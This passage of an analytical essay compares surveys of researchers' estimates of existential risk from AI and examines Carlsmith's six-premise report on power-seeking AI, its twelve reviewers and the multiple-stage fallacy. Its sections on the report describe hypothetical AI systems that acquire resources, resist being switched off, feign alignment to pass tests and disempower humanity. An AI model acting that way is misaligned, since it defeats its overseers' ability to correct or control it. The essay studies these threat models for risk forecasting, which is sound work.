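The definition of the event makes the gap between the two surveys harder to explain. Clarke and colleagues counted any existential catastrophe that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This includes war and misuse, which Bensinger's intent question leaves out, and some disasters caused by too little AI. A commenter under the LessWrong copy of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* imagined a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AGI would have prevented, had anyone built one. An organiser confirmed that they had meant to count such cases, but conceded that the instructions should have made this clear.

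Anyone who took both surveys and read them as intended should therefore have given the higher number in 2020. If misalignment accounts for half of the 2020 median, the figure to set beside Bensinger's 30% is about 5%, and the gap is sixfold. (That is only a rough guide, since it multiplies two medians, and some of the "other" scenarios may also have involved misalignment.)

#### Chance and non-response

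Nine of the 43 people who gave Bensinger a single number for the intent question answered 10% or less, whereas at least half of the 2020 respondents gave a total of 10% or less. If both groups had been random samples of the same population, a difference that large would occur less than 1% of the time, so chance is not a good explanation.

Response bias occurs when people who reply hold different views from those who do not. Bensinger's survey had a lower response rate, 38% against 56%, and a much shorter form. Bensinger suggested that a two-question form might attract busier people, or people less interested in the subject. For non-response to explain the whole gap, at least 59 of the roughly 117 recipients would have to put the probability at 10% or less. Nine respondents did, so 50 of the 73 people who did not reply would have to as well. That is 68% of non-respondents, compared with 21%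 of respondents. Some response bias is likely, but hardly enough to explain the whole gap.

#### MIRI's share of the replies

MIRI researchers, who are known for pessimism, made up a larger share of Bensinger's 2021 sample than of the 2020 sample. Among respondents who named an employer, five of 27 worked at MIRI in 2021, compared with one of 43 in 2020. The means for each employer come from *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey* (2021), where Bensinger invited readers to guess the results before publication, and the ranges come from the published answers.

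| Employer | Respondents | Mean, research question | Mean, intent question | Range, intent question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 70% | 80% | 66–98% |
| CHAI | 2 | 39% | 39% | 15–63% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 16% | 35% | 6–50% |
| FHI | 10 | 19% | 27% | 10–56% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 13% | 21% | 2–30% |

The lowest answer from MIRI was higher than the highest from any other named employer, so a few extra replies from MIRI can change the average a lot. The mean for all 27 respondents is 37%. If MIRI's share of them had been one in 43, as in 2020, the mean would have been about 29%, much closer to the 2020 mean of 23%.

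The median hardly depends on MIRI. Without its five declared employees, the median of the remaining answers is still 30%. Among the 22 people who named another employer, the median is 26% and the mean is 28%. The 17 people who named no employer could also include MIRI staff, but at most 12, because only 17 people on the mailing list were from MIRI. Even if those 12 gave the 12 highest answers in that group, removing them would leave a median of about 17%. MIRI's share therefore explains much of the difference between the means but little of the difference between the medians.

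#### Other employers and other kinds of work

The groups that only Bensinger surveyed do not explain the gap either. OpenAI had the lowest mean in the table, and no respondent gave DeepMind as their affiliation. At FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy, which received both surveys, the median for the intent question was 25%.

The people whom only Clarke and colleagues invited could have pulled the 2020 median down if they were numerous and much less worried than the others. Suppose the other 2020 respondents resembled Bensinger's, with 21% answering 10% or less. If three quarters of these invitees answered 10% or less, they would have to make up more than half of the sample to bring the median down to 10%. If all of them did, a little over a third would be enough. Clarke and colleagues' summary has no breakdown by employer, so either is possible.

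The 2021 answers suggest that newcomers may have been less worried because more of them worked on policy. The median for the intent question was 35% among people who described themselves only as technical researchers and about 17% among those who described themselves only as governance or strategy researchers. The second group had only ten people, but the difference is large, and several of the organisations that Clarke and colleagues added specialise in policy. Bensinger similarly suspected that the 2020 survey had reached more people who had carefully worked out a forecast but mainly worked in another area.

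In 2020, respondents working in government and policy also gave somewhat more weight to war and misuse, while those in technical jobs gave somewhat more to failures of alignment. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports the difference as roughly 10% versus 15%.

#### The sound of the question

Clarke and colleagues asked about an "existential catastrophe", while Bensinger asked about a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been. One of the 2020 organisers thought the two phrases meant much the same but that Bensinger's sounded more likely. The organiser also suspected that some of the 2020 respondents had skipped the definition and pictured extinction.

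For that mistake alone to turn 30% into 10%, the typical respondent would have to consider catastrophes that people survive twice as likely as extinction. Some researchers hold that view, but it is unlikely that most of a group would. Bensinger's wording could also have raised answers, as it did for the respondent who counted futures without advanced AI and so answered 50% instead of about 15%. If a handful of others near the middle did the same without saying so, correcting their answers would lower the median noticeably. Wording can therefore account for part of the gap.

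#### The answer menu

In 2020, respondents chose from a list of 33 options from 0.0001% to 100%. Fourteen were below 10%, and only two, 95% and 100%, were above 90%. A respondent who believed 98% had to pick one of those two, although 2% was an option. Bensinger, who let people type any number in his own survey, argued that respondents infer from so many fine gradations at the low end that low answers are normal.

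According to *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk*, the organisers used a list because of advice they had received. The advice was that people reason poorly about very small probabilities when they have to supply the number themselves, and that sliding scales take about twice as long and distort the answers because people like to move the slider away from its starting point.

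Answer options can influence people's answers. In an experiment with 133 participants, *Asking difficult questions* found that people reported doing everyday activities more often when the scale offered higher values, because they used the range of options as a frame of reference. As the paper's subtitle states, this effect grows with the complexity of the task, and estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe is a very complex task.

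Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, described a much larger effect on estimates of extinction risk in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Several hundred members of the public gave a median probability of 2% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The researchers then showed them eight or ten unlikely events with their true probabilities and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. When the researchers removed the lowest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained.

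AI researchers probably don't behave like that. An employee of the institute, commenting under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, expected the effect to be weaker among experts, who mostly had views already. The 2020 answers support this. The lowest estimate was 0.1%, so nobody used the three smallest options on the list. The middle option, the seventeenth of 33, was 20%, so anyone who drifted towards the centre of the list would have ended up above the actual median. The same respondents gave a median of 25% for a world without further longtermist work, so they were willing to choose higher numbers when they thought the question called for them. The list of options may have moved some answers from, say, 15% to 8%, but it is unlikely to have cut the median to a third of what it would otherwise have been.

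#### The person asking

The forum argument before the poll could have raised the answers through anchoring, in which people adjust too little from a number they have seen, or through a wish to please Bensinger. Respondents knew who would see their answers, and the form recorded their names, which Bensinger removed before publication. For the 2020 survey, the three organisers promised that only they would see the raw data.

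Social pressure can also push answers down. One respondent to the 2020 survey recalled feeling uneasy about giving 65% to things that reputable colleagues would probably put at 10%. This respondent still reported their real estimate, but others may have lowered theirs. Michael Aird objected that fear of looking strange should matter most when people publish estimates under their own names, and that earlier anonymous surveys had also produced lower numbers than Bensinger's.

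Readers' guesses from before the results came out give a little more evidence. One reader predicted each employer's mean on the intent question: 60% for MIRI, 18% for CHAI, 15% for OpenAI, 11% for FHI and 8% for Open Philanthropy. Every group's actual mean was higher, and Open Philanthropy's was more than four times the guess. Aird's predictions for the research question, a mean of 14% and a median of 6%, were less than half the actual figures. If Bensinger's involvement had mainly encouraged MIRI colleagues to reply, only the MIRI figures and the overall average should have surprised people. An anchor that affected everyone fits the results better, but so does the simpler possibility that researchers were more worried in private than their public statements suggested.

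The strongest explanations are the mix of respondents, especially the balance between technical and governance work, and the different impressions that the two wordings gave. Bensinger's influence as the person asking is plausible but untested. The two surveys differed in all three respects at once, so each could account for a few points or much more. An organiser could easily test some of this by giving half of the respondents a list of answers and the other half a blank box, or by assigning the two wordings at random. Samples of 44 or 75 would reveal only a large effect, such as a threefold difference.

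### The survey of February 2026

In a later survey, in February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risk and AI safety, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. The median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers from 5% to 95%.

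Whether the estimates have risen or fallen depends on the starting point. The 2026 figure is more than double the 2020 median of 10%, but slightly below the 2021 median of 30% for the intent question. The 2026 question also has a deadline, and its nearest equivalent from 2020 is the 5% estimate for the following fifty years. Compared with that estimate, the increase would be fivefold.

The event being estimated also changed, so none of these comparisons is exact. The 2026 question does not mention AI as the cause, so a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that wiped out humanity would count. Disempowerment also differs from a loss of value. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that humans would permanently lose power, and added that such a future might not be bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had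 a major influence on it. Two people with the same expectations about the future could therefore give answers that differ by tens of percentage points.

A cut-off in 2100 matters less now than it did in 2020, when respondents placed about half of the risk more than fifty years away. In 2026, 73% of respondents gave at least a 50% chance that AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy would exist by 2035, and for people who expect that, the cut-off excludes very little of the risk.

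The 2020 and 2021 surveys went to researchers, while the summit's respondents were leaders invited by its organisers. One critic argued that the guest list favoured people who already shared a particular set of ideas. The critic also argued that the organisers had recommended essays arguing for prioritising the danger that people will use AI to seize power, which the survey then asked about. Forty-three of the 59 respondents wanted more effort on that danger, while respondents on average favoured slightly less effort on takeover by misaligned AI. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably filled in the form before reading the essays.

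Measuring a trend would require asking the same people the same question more than once. The closest evidence in the three surveys is from 2020, when 69% said they had lowered their estimate for superintelligence, but this relies on their memory of what they used to think.

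## Splitting the event into premises: the power-seeking report and its twelve reviewers

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) set out one argument for catastrophe as a chain of six premises, gave each a probability and multiplied the six together. Open Philanthropy then asked other people to assign their own probabilities to the same premises. The twelve published overall estimates range from 0.00002% to above 77%. Survey respondents explained their numbers in a short comment, if at all, but here readers can see which premises the reviewers disagreed on.

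### Systems that could seek power

The argument is about a particular kind of AI, which Carlsmith calls an APS system. The letters stand for advanced, planning and strategically aware:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring great power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
- Agentic planning: the system makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
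- Strategic awareness: the model is accurate enough to represent what would happen if the system gained or kept power over people.

A strategically aware system could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it tried to stop people from switching it off. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plans its moves but has no strategic awareness because it models only the board. A language model that writes a business plan on request counts as a planner in this sense only if it chooses its words to further an objective of its own. Carlsmith deliberately set a low bar for APS systems, so some might not be very dangerous even in large numbers.

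The step from planning to danger depends on instrumental convergence, the claim that power is useful for almost any goal. Suppose a company trains an APS system to attract clicks to a website, and the system ends up pursuing only clicks. It could get more clicks with more computers, and it would get none if somebody switched it off, so it has a reason to acquire computers and to avoid being switched off. Carlsmith limited his report to power-seeking because other misaligned systems seem much easier to contain. They can do harm with the power they already have, but they won't try to keep it when people step in.

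### Six premises and one product

Every premise has to come true by 2070. Carlsmith chose that year because he and many of his readers could expect to live long enough to see whether he was right. The first probability is for timelines, and each later one is conditional on all the earlier premises.

1. Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. 65%
2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them. 80%
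3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. 40%
4. High-impact failures: some deployed APS systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. 65%
5. Disempowerment: this power-seeking grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power. 40%
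6. Catastrophe: that loss of power is an existential catastrophe. 95%

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%.

Out of a thousand possible futures, APS systems become feasible by 2070 in 650, and in 520 of those there are also strong incentives to build them. In 208 of those, building aligned systems is much harder than building misaligned ones that are still attractive to deploy. Power-seeking AI then causes a trillion dollars of damage in 135, disempowers humanity in 54 and brings about an existential catastrophe in 51. Most of the safe futures are ones in which nobody can build APS systems by 2070 (350) or alignment turns out to be manageable (312). In only 81 do people suffer a trillion-dollar failure and then regain control. Someone with these probabilities who saw such a failure, and accepted the earlier premises, would have to raise their estimate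 of existential catastrophe from 5% to 38%.

### The reasons behind each number

For timelines, Carlsmith drew on other Open Philanthropy research, including a model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra that put the probability of "transformative" AI by 2070 above 65%. He did not argue for the figure at length, and encouraged readers with other forecasts to use their own.

Carlsmith expected planning and strategic awareness to be useful for many tasks, and thought they might also emerge as by-products of making systems more sophisticated. The incentives premise can hold even if nobody wants these properties for their own sake. He explains that if people will buy tables and the only tables anyone can make are flammable, there are incentives to make flammable tables. The remaining 20% mostly reflects the possibility that collections of specialised systems do the work instead.

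The alignment difficulty premise is the easiest to misread because it compares two difficulties. Carlsmith thought it would be very hard to build an APS system that would never seek power under any circumstances. Developers train systems to score well on some measure, and a system can score well while pursuing something other than what the measure was meant to capture. But the premise covers only the situations a system would meet once deployed, and Carlsmith was more hopeful about those. Tests would probably expose many faults, and the threat of lawsuits or regulation would make companies wary of systems they did not trust. A system could pass the tests by pretending to be aligned, but only if it cared about being deployed, stood to gain enough from it and avoided detection. He was unsure how common that would be.

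A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expected warning shots, visible but survivable failures, before anything on that scale, so this premise assumes that people fail to respond to them adequately. He gave it 65% partly because he was pessimistic about international coordination, citing climate change as an example. He gave disempowerment a lower probability because damage on that scale is still far from the end of human control, though he thought a world that had suffered it would be in serious trouble. He said he hadn't thought very much about the 95% for catastrophe. The other 5% allows for AI systems that happen to create a good future.

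Carlsmith put little weight on the exact result. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the product ranged from roughly 0.1% to 40%, according to the form sent to reviewers. The current text of the report gives the low end as about 1%. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. He also had two doubts that went beyond any single premise. The story felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and such stories are usually wrong. The people he discussed it with most, including friends and colleagues, were also heavily selected for being worried about AI. He tried to adjust his numbers for both doubts but did not claim to have done so precisely.

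In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen to above 10%. The note gives only the new total, so readers cannot tell which premises he revised. Shorter timelines alone could hardly explain the rise, because even certainty that APS systems will be feasible by 2070 would raise the product only to about 8%. A change to a single premise could bring the product above 10% only if the probability of either alignment difficulty or disempowerment rose from 40% to about 78%.

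In a later essay, Carlsmith pointed out that a consistent person should never think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double. Their current probability should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, so if someone at 5% thought they would probably reach 10%, that average would already be above 5%. By that rule, in April 2021 he should have given at most even odds to the change he reported thirteen months later.

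### The questionnaire and the twelve reviewers

Open Philanthropy approached some potential reviewers because it expected them to disagree with the report, in one direction or the other, and others to learn how thoughtful people from different backgrounds would react. It also sent an invitation to the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford whose staff were mostly philosophers and economists. It did not prioritise recruiting machine-learning researchers.

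The reviewers answered a form with 20 questions, as shown in Leopold Aschenbrenner's copy, *Alignment report reviewer questions* (Aschenbrenner, 2021). For each part of the argument, they read a summary, said whether the reasoning was persuasive and gave a probability for the premise. The form stated each premise in full, along with the other premises it assumed. Near the end, reviewers commented on Carlsmith's own six probabilities and gave their overall probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from scenarios where all six premises are true.

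A footnote in the form explained the probabilities using a hypothetical choice between two bets. Someone who thinks an event is less than 10% likely should prefer a bet that pays $10,000 if a ten-sided die shows a 1 over a bet that pays $10,000 if the event happens.

Reviewers saw Carlsmith's numbers before giving their own, and some seem to have started from them. Four of the 11 people who gave a figure for incentives chose exactly 80%, the same as Carlsmith. Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's numbers for incentives, alignment difficulty and high-impact failures, and changed the other three, where he had specific objections. That is a sensible way to review an argument, but it probably made the reviewers' estimates for some premises closer together than they would have been if the reviewers hadn't seen Carlsmith's.

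Only four of the named reviewers were clearly alignment researchers, even counting work on strategy and governance. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, and Neel Nanda did technical work, while Ben Garfinkel of FHI and Daniel Kokotajlo worked on strategy and forecasting. Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace are philosophers. Eli Lifland is a forecaster, and Aschenbrenner, whose background was in economics, called himself "less steeped in the AI debate". The two anonymous reviewers were a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist.

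The four alignment researchers gave totals of 0.4%, 9%, 65% and above 77%. The highest is more than 190 times the lowest, so disagreement between specialists and outsiders does not explain the spread.

Carlsmith published the answers and his replies in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public. Carlsmith added Lifland's review in October 2022 and Levinstein's in July 2023, so some of the numbers below may be almost two years apart. (In October 2023 he also added forecasts by 21 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts.) The reviewers gave the totals in the table themselves, and not all are exact products of the other columns.

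| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Total | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | Too little argument that AI systems would seek power |
| Anonymous 2 | above 99%, or above 0.99% | 50% | none given | above 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | below 0.001% | Neglects the links between misuse and misalignment |
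| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | Developers may easily select for systems that don't seek power |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | Rivals and other AI systems would keep a misaligned one in check |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% | Warning shots would let people prevent large failures |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% | Learning to build APS systems means learning how their goals work |
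| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | Humans perhaps ought to have given the AI systems power anyway |
| *Carlsmith* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | Treats the people who deploy AI as too rational |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% | Too little on the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AI |
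| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | Underrates the danger from having many developers |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% | Suitable warning shots may never come |
| Soares | 85% | none given | 95% | 95% for the last three premises together | | | above 77% | Society would respond too badly to survive even a fairly easy problem |

Thorstad and Soares, the reviewers at the two ends of the table, have also taken opposite sides on instrumental convergence elsewhere. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad raised five challenges to mathematical results that are supposed to establish it. One of the two models he examined was by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares.

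### Irregular entries

Soares used a shorter version of the argument from an appendix to Carlsmith's report, which has three premises instead of six: APS systems are feasible, aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that are still tempting to deploy, and deployed systems disempower people on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's own figures for these are 65%, 35% and 20%, which again give about 5%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and added that the numbers seemed a bit too low. Because he used the shorter version, his 95% for alignment difficulty, unlike everyone else's figure, does not assume strong incentives. He also replaced the definition of an APS system with his own idea of AI worth worrying about, roughly a system capable of long and deep chains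 of thought. He expected the difference to matter little, but conceded that it might explain some of the disagreement.

Wallace left the catastrophe premise blank. His other five probabilities multiply to 1.7%, close to his total of 2%, so he apparently assumed that permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe.

Anonymous 2's row is the least reliable. This reviewer gave no figure for alignment difficulty, and their figure for timelines could mean either near certainty or about one in a hundred. Their answer for catastrophe, far below 0.1%, implies that humanity's permanent loss of all power would almost certainly not be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's table marks this answer as a possible misreading. The reviewer may have given the overall probability of catastrophe instead of its probability once humanity has lost power. If so, multiplying it by the other entries counts their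 doubts about the other premises twice. If their catastrophe figure were close to 100%, their other answers would allow a total of up to about 0.5%, several hundred times the maximum Carlsmith's table reports for them.

Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six premises multiply to 44%, but he gave a total of 65%. He chose the higher figure because he suspected, as Soares did, that multiplying the probabilities of many premises gives too low a result. This alleged error is known as the multiple-stage fallacy.

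Even reviewers who gave a probability for every premise did not always interpret the premises in the same way. Aschenbrenner thought that if people ever let AI systems take over, the systems would probably be only subtly misaligned, such as an AI that maximises GDP and neglects opera. He gave disempowerment 20%, and said he was mostly counting only catastrophic cases. But if he had already excluded harmless takeovers, his probability for the final premise, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, should have been close to 100%, and he gave 50%. He acknowledged that his views fitted Carlsmith's scheme less well at this point. Counting the chance of a harmless takeover only once would roughly double his total, to 1%.

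In his answers to *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Garfinkel praised the report as much clearer than almost all other writing on the subject, but found it hard to say which outcomes count as permanent disempowerment. A world where AI systems kill or imprison everyone obviously counts, but he was unsure about the world of *The Age of Em*, a book by the economist Robin Hanson in which software copies of human brains run the economy. Carlsmith replied that the answer depends on whether the copies are human and on how far people chose the change. He considered a takeover through voluntary trades an edge case if the trades left everyone involved better off but most humans would have rejected the result on reflection.

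Garfinkel also questioned what counts as a "system". Large engineering projects take many people, and may likewise take many AIs. A fully automated corporation might consist of thousands of specialised programs that each do little planning, yet behave like a planner as a whole. To understand its faults, it might be more useful to study how institutions go wrong than how one neural network learns its goals. Garfinkel was more optimistic about that kind of future, and Carlsmith agreed. Two reviewers who both gave the incentives premise 80% could therefore be picturing very different systems, and so have reason to assign different probabilities to the later premises.

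### Two ways to reach 2%

Anonymous 1 and Wallace both gave a total probability of 2% but disagreed about the premises, which a survey asking only for the total would not have shown. Anonymous 1 thought it 90% likely that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, but only 10% likely that misaligned ones would then do a trillion dollars of damage. Wallace gave the same two premises probabilities of 10% and 95%.

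If both reviewers learned only that APS systems are feasible, Wallace's estimate would rise tenfold, to between 17% and 20%, depending on whether the calculation starts from the product of his premise probabilities or his rounded total. Anonymous 1's would rise only from 2.3% to 2.5%. If they learned instead that misaligned systems had caused a trillion dollars of damage, with the earlier premises all true, Anonymous 1's estimate would rise to 63% and Wallace's to about 75%. Reassuring Wallace would therefore require evidence about the pace of AI progress, while Anonymous 1 would want evidence about whether companies and governments learn from early failures.

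Splitting the event into premises also lets people check some of the estimates before 2070. They can check the overall probability only after a catastrophe or half a century without one. They will know much earlier whether anyone has built an APS system and whether there were strong incentives to do so, at least if they can agree on the definitions.

### Risks outside the premises

The estimates exclude any catastrophe after 2070. Carlsmith says a later deadline would raise his numbers, but the effect would differ among reviewers. Wallace gave a 10% chance that APS systems would arrive by 2070, but his other answers would still imply a serious risk if the systems arrived a few years later. Soares said he would give much better odds of survival if AGI came only after 2070, and most of his hope rested on having more time than he expected.

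Carlsmith also leaves out disasters that do not involve misaligned power-seeking, such as people using AI to seize control of the world. Anonymous 2 objected that misuse and misalignment are connected, since an early case of misuse might be the warning shot that makes people more careful with AI in general. In the table, only Lifland also estimated the total risk, including scenarios outside the premises. He gave 30% to the scenarios that fit Carlsmith's argument and 35–40% to an existential catastrophe caused by AI in any way.

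Even a catastrophe caused by power-seeking AI before 2070 can fall outside the premises. Someone might accidentally deploy a dangerous system that did not look attractive to deploy. Researchers might build one out of curiosity, without strong incentives. A system that does not meet the definition of APS might also seek power. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two to his 5% for such cases. Soares also expected some of the danger to come from accidental deployment and from surprising violations of some clause of the premises.

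The premises also don't show how much anyone could do about the risk. Aschenbrenner wanted to know how much of it a few extra decades of technical research could remove, and how much was bad luck that nobody could prevent. Carlsmith agreed that this was important but had deliberately left it out. Bensinger did try to measure it with his question about research, though respondents had trouble with the question.

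These exclusions affect comparisons with the surveys. Carlsmith's original 5% matches the 2020 survey's median for the following fifty years, but that median also covered war and misuse, while Carlsmith's figure covered only misaligned power-seeking.

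## Checking whether multiplication understates the risk

Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% as his total because he distrusted the multiplication. If he was right, multiplying across six premises makes Carlsmith's 5% and most of the reviewers' totals too low.

Yudkowsky named this suspected error the multiple-stage fallacy in a Facebook post in 2016. Someone lists the stages an event has to pass through, gives each a probability, multiplies them and gets a small number. Ten stages at 90% each give 35%, and twenty give 12%. Anyone who keeps adding plausible stages can make almost any event look unlikely, including events that go on to happen.

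Yudkowsky's main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each. By the following March, Trump had passed four. Silver's numbers for the last two implied a 25% chance of the nomination, while prediction markets put it at 74%. Yudkowsky accepted that a low figure might have been reasonable in August. He objected to the 50% for the late stages, which should have been estimated on the assumption that Trump had already passed the earlier ones.

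### Three errors in the inputs

Multiplication is a valid method, because the probability that several things all happen is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. The errors come from the probabilities people estimate for each step.

Suppose a disaster happens only if three safeguards all fail, and the government that runs them is equally likely to be competent or incompetent. Each safeguard fails 10% of the time under a competent government and 90% of the time under an incompetent one. Before anyone knows which kind of government it is, each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing.

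If three safeguards each have a 50% chance of failing, multiplying those chances gives a 12.5% chance that all three fail. This is wrong because it treats the failures as independent. If one safeguard has failed, the government is probably incompetent, so the next has an 82% chance of failing. If two have failed, the last has an 89% chance of failing. The chance that all three fail is therefore 50% × 82% × 89%, or 36.5%, almost three times as high as 12.5%.

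A more careful person might remember to condition but overlook the correlation between the three safeguards, which all depend on the government's competence. They might raise the later figures only to 60% and 65%, and get 19.5%. Yudkowsky suspects that even people who know the rule make this mistake, because imagining a surprise changes their minds much less than experiencing one.

People also avoid extreme probabilities. If the right figure for each of six premises is 97%, the product is 83%. Someone who thinks 97% sounds overconfident and writes 90% each time gets 53%. Yudkowsky thinks people who have read a lot about overconfidence are especially prone to this error.

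He adds that some events can happen without every stage on the list. Silver's last stage was a fight at the party convention, but the encyclopedia-style entry *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Trump won so many delegates that there was no fight. The entry also calls the fallacy "purported", and people have disputed it from the start.

Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that he had conditioned each step on the earlier ones, that he knew of no other likely route to success, and that he would like to see more examples before anyone called the approach a fallacy. One commenter defended Yudkowsky by showing how hard it is to condition correctly. Kaufman's numbers gave only about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen and kept frozen without mishap. Anyone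 who learned that this had happened should suspect that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, and would have to revise the probabilities of most later steps too. Another comment quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that the top forecasters used this kind of estimate all the time.

### The charge against Carlsmith

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argued that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps end up with a probability near 1 in 2<sup>*n*</sup>. That is about 1.6% for Carlsmith's six premises and 12.5% for the shorter, three-premise version. Carlsmith's 5% is between these, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the form of the argument.

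Carlsmith's two versions are weak evidence against this, since he may have made them agree on purpose. His six probabilities in the longer version multiply to about 5% and have a geometric mean of 61%. Three premises at 61% would give 23%, but his figures for the shorter version also multiply to about 5%, so he evidently wasn't just writing down a comfortable number for each premise.

Soares tried the same thing on himself. He guessed that his quick numbers for the six premises would give a total below the 77% he had reached with three, and they gave 69%. The longer list lowered his estimate by eight percentage points, which is far too little to explain the gap between his total and Carlsmith's.

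Carlsmith replied that some claims do need many things to happen, and that multiplying is right for those, as when someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. He thought the skill was to divide an argument where it naturally divides and to make any common cause a separate premise. He suggested three possible common causes: fast AI progress, general incompetence in society, and Yudkowsky being right about AI in general. He saw little reason for the difficulty of alignment to depend on when AI arrives, but he did see a link between a trillion-dollar failure and the loss of human control, and was considering a higher probability for disempowerment because of it.

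He also doubted that many catastrophes would happen without his premises being true. Almost any scenario in which AI takes over involves a trillion dollars of damage and the loss of human power, so those premises add no extra condition. He thought the exceptions made up far less than half of the risk.

### Counting what survival requires

Carlsmith's premises describe what has to go wrong, so humanity is safe if any one of them is false. Soares also objected to this framing, because he thinks many things have to go right for humanity to survive. Shortening the list of premises would not address this objection.

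To show the difference, Soares imagined that survival to 2070 requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and competently. Someone trying to be moderate might give these 50%, 75% and 60%. The product is a 22.5% chance of survival, which leaves a 77.5% chance of disaster. He said these weren't his own numbers. His point was that the same cautious habits produce a low estimate of risk when the list contains conditions for catastrophe and a high one when it contains conditions for survival.

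Carlsmith answered that the estimate then depends on whether survival really requires all three conditions. Humanity might survive even with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. If humanity always survives when all three conditions hold, and survives 30% of the time when at least one fails, its chance of survival is about 46%, twice the original figure. The estimate of survival when a condition fails therefore matters as much as the estimates for the conditions themselves.

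Lifland made a related proposal in his review of the report. He wanted forecasters to estimate the chance of reaching a state where an existential catastrophe has become extremely unlikely. He compared this to a "win condition" in a strategy board game, a position players often aim for because they are fairly sure to win from it. He described a possible intermediate state in which the main developers agree to slow down, weaker AI systems help to police dangerous ones, and researchers complete a great deal of alignment work.

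He thought Carlsmith's framing led readers to picture one AI system, or one group of systems, and ask whether it would disempower humanity. But safety requires that no developer deploys such a system. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of deploying one, the chance that at least one developer would do so would be 64%. A reader who pictured a single developer would find 64% absurdly high.

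Carlsmith agreed that the report could have emphasized more the need for a state where nobody deploys such systems. But he objected that asking about the chance of a near-ideal future is too broad, because that chance also depends on misuse, other existential risks and whether people make good use of a safe world. Lifland replied that a state can be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe without being close to ideal.

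The 2070 deadline complicates Lifland's proposal because by then humanity might have suffered a catastrophe, reached safety, or remained in danger. Someone could assign these outcomes probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%. The low chance of safety would be consistent with the low chance of catastrophe by 2070, though it would suggest a lot of risk after that date.

#### The same error in reverse

Listing many routes to disaster can inflate the total probability, just as listing many premises can shrink it. If ten mutually exclusive routes each have a true probability of 1%, the total is 10%. Someone who assigns each route 5%, which still sounds low, gets 50%. People rarely add up such lists explicitly. More often they say that things could go wrong in many ways and conclude that the risk is high, which makes the error harder to spot.

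Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, gives a good example of how this can happen, although he thinks the risk is very high. Suppose that surviving superintelligence for a century means surviving it in each of a hundred years, and someone cautiously gives each year a 99% chance of survival, without any particular reason for choosing that number. Multiplying the yearly chances gives a 37% chance of surviving the century, and so a 63% chance that superintelligence kills everyone.

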